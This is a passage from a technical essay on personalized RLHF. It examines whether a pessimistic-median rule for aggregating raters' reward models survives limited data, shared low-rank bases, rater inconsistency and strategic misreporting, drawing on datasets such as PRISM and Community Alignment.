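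The pessimistic median rule needs more than good predictions, though. It raises a feature above neutral only if more than half of the raters have ranges entirely above zero. Suppose the basis contains a single reward, all comparisons differ by one unit of it, and the developer wants 95 percent confidence that all the raters' ranges are correct. With PRISM's 1,500 raters and 19 comparisons each, a rater's range excludes zero only if they choose the same side all 19 times. A rater who favours the reward 70 percent of the time would do that in about one of every 900 sets of 19 comparisons.

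In Community Alignment, the requirement is about 52 choices out of 67, which the same rater meets about 11 percent of the time. Even if everyone favoured the reward 70 percent of the time, the rule would ignore it in both datasets, although the pooled comparisons would clearly show the preference. With 1,500 raters, about 110 comparisons each would be enough to prevent this. The 40 Reddit workers already supply far more comparisons than they would need.

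Before the rule could use LoRe's weights, the developer would also have to allow negative ones. LoRe's weights are never negative and add up to one, but in a box the rule decides by the signs of the medians. Without negative weights, the rule could never lower a shared reward, even if most raters disliked it.

### How a rater can influence the basis

One rater's labels can change the other raters' estimates through a shared basis, as in the joint fitting by Zhong and colleagues, so the proof that raters can't gain by lying no longer applies. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) has the same property because its personal reward models share a matrix.

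For example, suppose three raters have weights (1, −0.1), (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1), and the policy features can take any value in the box [−1, 1]². If the developer fits each rater separately, the median weight on the second feature is −0.1, and the third rater can't change its sign. Suppose the developer instead assumes that all three weight vectors are multiples of one shared direction and finds that direction by least squares. When all three raters report honestly, the direction is about (1, −0.03), and the policy features are (1, −1). If the third rater reports (1, 0.5), the direction becomes about (1, 0.11). The fitted weight on the second feature is then positive for all three raters, including the two who dislike it. The policy features become (1, 1), and the third rater's utility rises from 0.9 to 1.1.

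One liar would usually move the shared directions much less in a basis trained on hundreds of raters. A developer could also learn the basis from one group and apply the rule to another. The second group could not influence the basis, so the proof would apply to that group, provided that the shared rewards can fill a box. LoRe's equal accuracy on both halves of PRISM suggests that this split would reduce accuracy only slightly. But the first group could still lie to shape the basis, so its members should have no stake in the final policy.

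The first group of raters should also have varied tastes. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that the population must reveal the shared directions that matter for individual recommendations. If nobody in the first group cares about a feature, a basis learned from their answers may omit it.

The answers that raters compare also have to vary. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15 percent of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, whereas people's preferences ranged widely from traditional to secular. Collecting more comparisons from such sets would do little to reveal who prefers traditional answers. Asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60 percent, and Community Alignment uses this approach.

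### Pooling raters into groups

A developer could instead treat a group of similar raters as one rater. In PRISM, a group would need 216 typical raters to have as many comparisons as features, which leaves six groups. In Community Alignment, a group would need 62 typical raters, which leaves 58 groups. Even groups of these sizes would not have enough comparisons to allow for noise.

Pooling also restores the incentive to exaggerate within each group, because the median only protects groups from one another. Suppose a group's fitted weight is roughly the average of its members' weights. If those are −0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, the average is −0.03. If the third member reports 1 instead of 0.4, the average rises to 0.17, and the group's weight goes from negative to positive. When the other groups are evenly split, this changes the policy in that member's favour.

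It is unclear whether fitting a model to each rater is worth the effort. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM raters back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. One was trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and another also learned a short representation of each rater. On a 100-point scale, raters scored the pooled model 4.3 points and the personalized model 5.8 points above an untuned one. The gap between the two may be small because raters largely agree about what makes a good answer, or because 19 comparisons reveal too little about how they differ.

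Language models could stand in for raters and supply more comparisons at low cost, but their answers would add many errors to an individual fit. In the same study, a simulator that had a rater's profile and read that rater's four conversations identified the rater's favourite 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Raters' own scores and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on the favourite 68.8 percent of the time.

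### Raters who contradict themselves

The 68.8 percent figure also shows that people are inconsistent within a single session. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for PRISM raters who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

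They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Less consistent raters rated harm about 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

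Random carelessness does less damage to a median than this kind of bias. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model a careless user with an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If an attentive user would choose the first answer with probability p, the careless one chooses it with probability

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2).

If a single rater has an attentiveness of 0.5, a 70 percent preference appears as 60 percent in the data. The fitted weight shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41 but keeps its sign, so with unlimited data the policy in a box would stay the same. With limited data, the rater must make about four times as many comparisons, or roughly 430 instead of 110 in the example with one shared reward.

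Pessimism makes the rule more sensitive to raters who have no opinion. Suppose 40 percent of raters clearly like a feature and the other 60 percent have no opinion and answer at random. In an ordinary median, the random answers mostly cancel, and the feature goes up. Under the pessimistic median, the ranges of most raters without an opinion include zero. Since these raters are a majority, the feature stays neutral.

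Filtering out careless raters may also remove sincere ones and keep strategic ones. Cai and Li show users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and treat those who rarely prefer the stronger one as inattentive. Their main analysis assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often on average. The filter might remove someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style, because they would look careless. A strategic rater could pass by choosing the stronger model's answer whenever they don't care about the topic.

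Some apparent contradictions are real preferences that a single set of weights can't express. Yu and colleagues describe a PRISM rater who preferred a neutral summary for one prompt and a detailed narrative for another. Their method chooses attributes such as "formal" or "concise" separately for each prompt, and it predicted about 66 percent of PRISM choices. A linear reward could do the same only if its features included interactions between style and topic, which would increase d again.

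### Substitutes for the confidence set

A common substitute for exact confidence sets is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score, or the average score minus a multiple of the spread. They hope the models will give different scores to answers that the data cover poorly.

For a linear last layer with more features than comparisons, the spread of the ensemble's predictions can be misleading. Gradient descent changes the weights only along tested directions, so each model keeps its starting weights in the untested ones. If all the models start from the same weights, their predictions do not differ along those untested directions, and the ensemble applies no penalty where the uncertainty is greatest. If they start from random weights, the penalty there depends on how widely the developer spread the starting weights, and the ensemble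 is useful only if that spread is a sensible prior. Like the confidence set, the ensemble does not protect against lying.

Another approach estimates a probability distribution over each rater's reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) does this using a basis shared across raters. A developer could take a cautious value from each rater's distribution and then take the median of those values. The distributions could be much narrower than the rule's confidence sets because they use other raters' data, but this again lets one rater influence another's estimate.

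Choosing questions well can also reduce uncertainty. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* uses a user's previous answers to pick the next comparison, aiming to learn as much as possible about their weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume a fixed list of comparisons, so their results don't cover adaptive questions, where a rater could lie early on to influence which questions come next.

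### Evidence of strategic misreporting

None of these studies identifies a rater who lied to steer a trained model. Kirk and colleagues warn that PRISM raters may not have reported their preferences honestly, but they did not measure how often this happened. They suggest that some people may have given a bad model the highest score because it was more fun to talk to or to provoke. Such a score would be strategic, since the top-rated model continued the conversation, but the aim would be a more entertaining chat rather than influence over a trained model.

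PRISM is unlikely to contain the behaviour that concerns Kleine Buening and colleagues, in which raters misreport their preferences to steer a model. Its raters earned £9 an hour for contributing to research, and nobody promised them a model that would follow their answers. Their honesty would be weak evidence that people would answer honestly if they expected the resulting model to affect them.

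Whether raters have such a stake depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who apply the designers' standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide how the system should behave. Designers can check the first group's answers against their own and overrule mistakes. Raters with authority have the most reason to lie, but designers can't check their answers this way because these raters may legitimately disagree with them.

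To measure strategic exaggeration directly, researchers could tell a random half of the raters that their answers will train a model they will all use, and the other half that their answers are only for research. If the first half gave more extreme answers on disputed topics but not on neutral ones, that would be evidence of exaggeration. *PRISM-X* shows that part of this is practical, since Kirk and colleagues brought raters back to use models trained on their own preferences.
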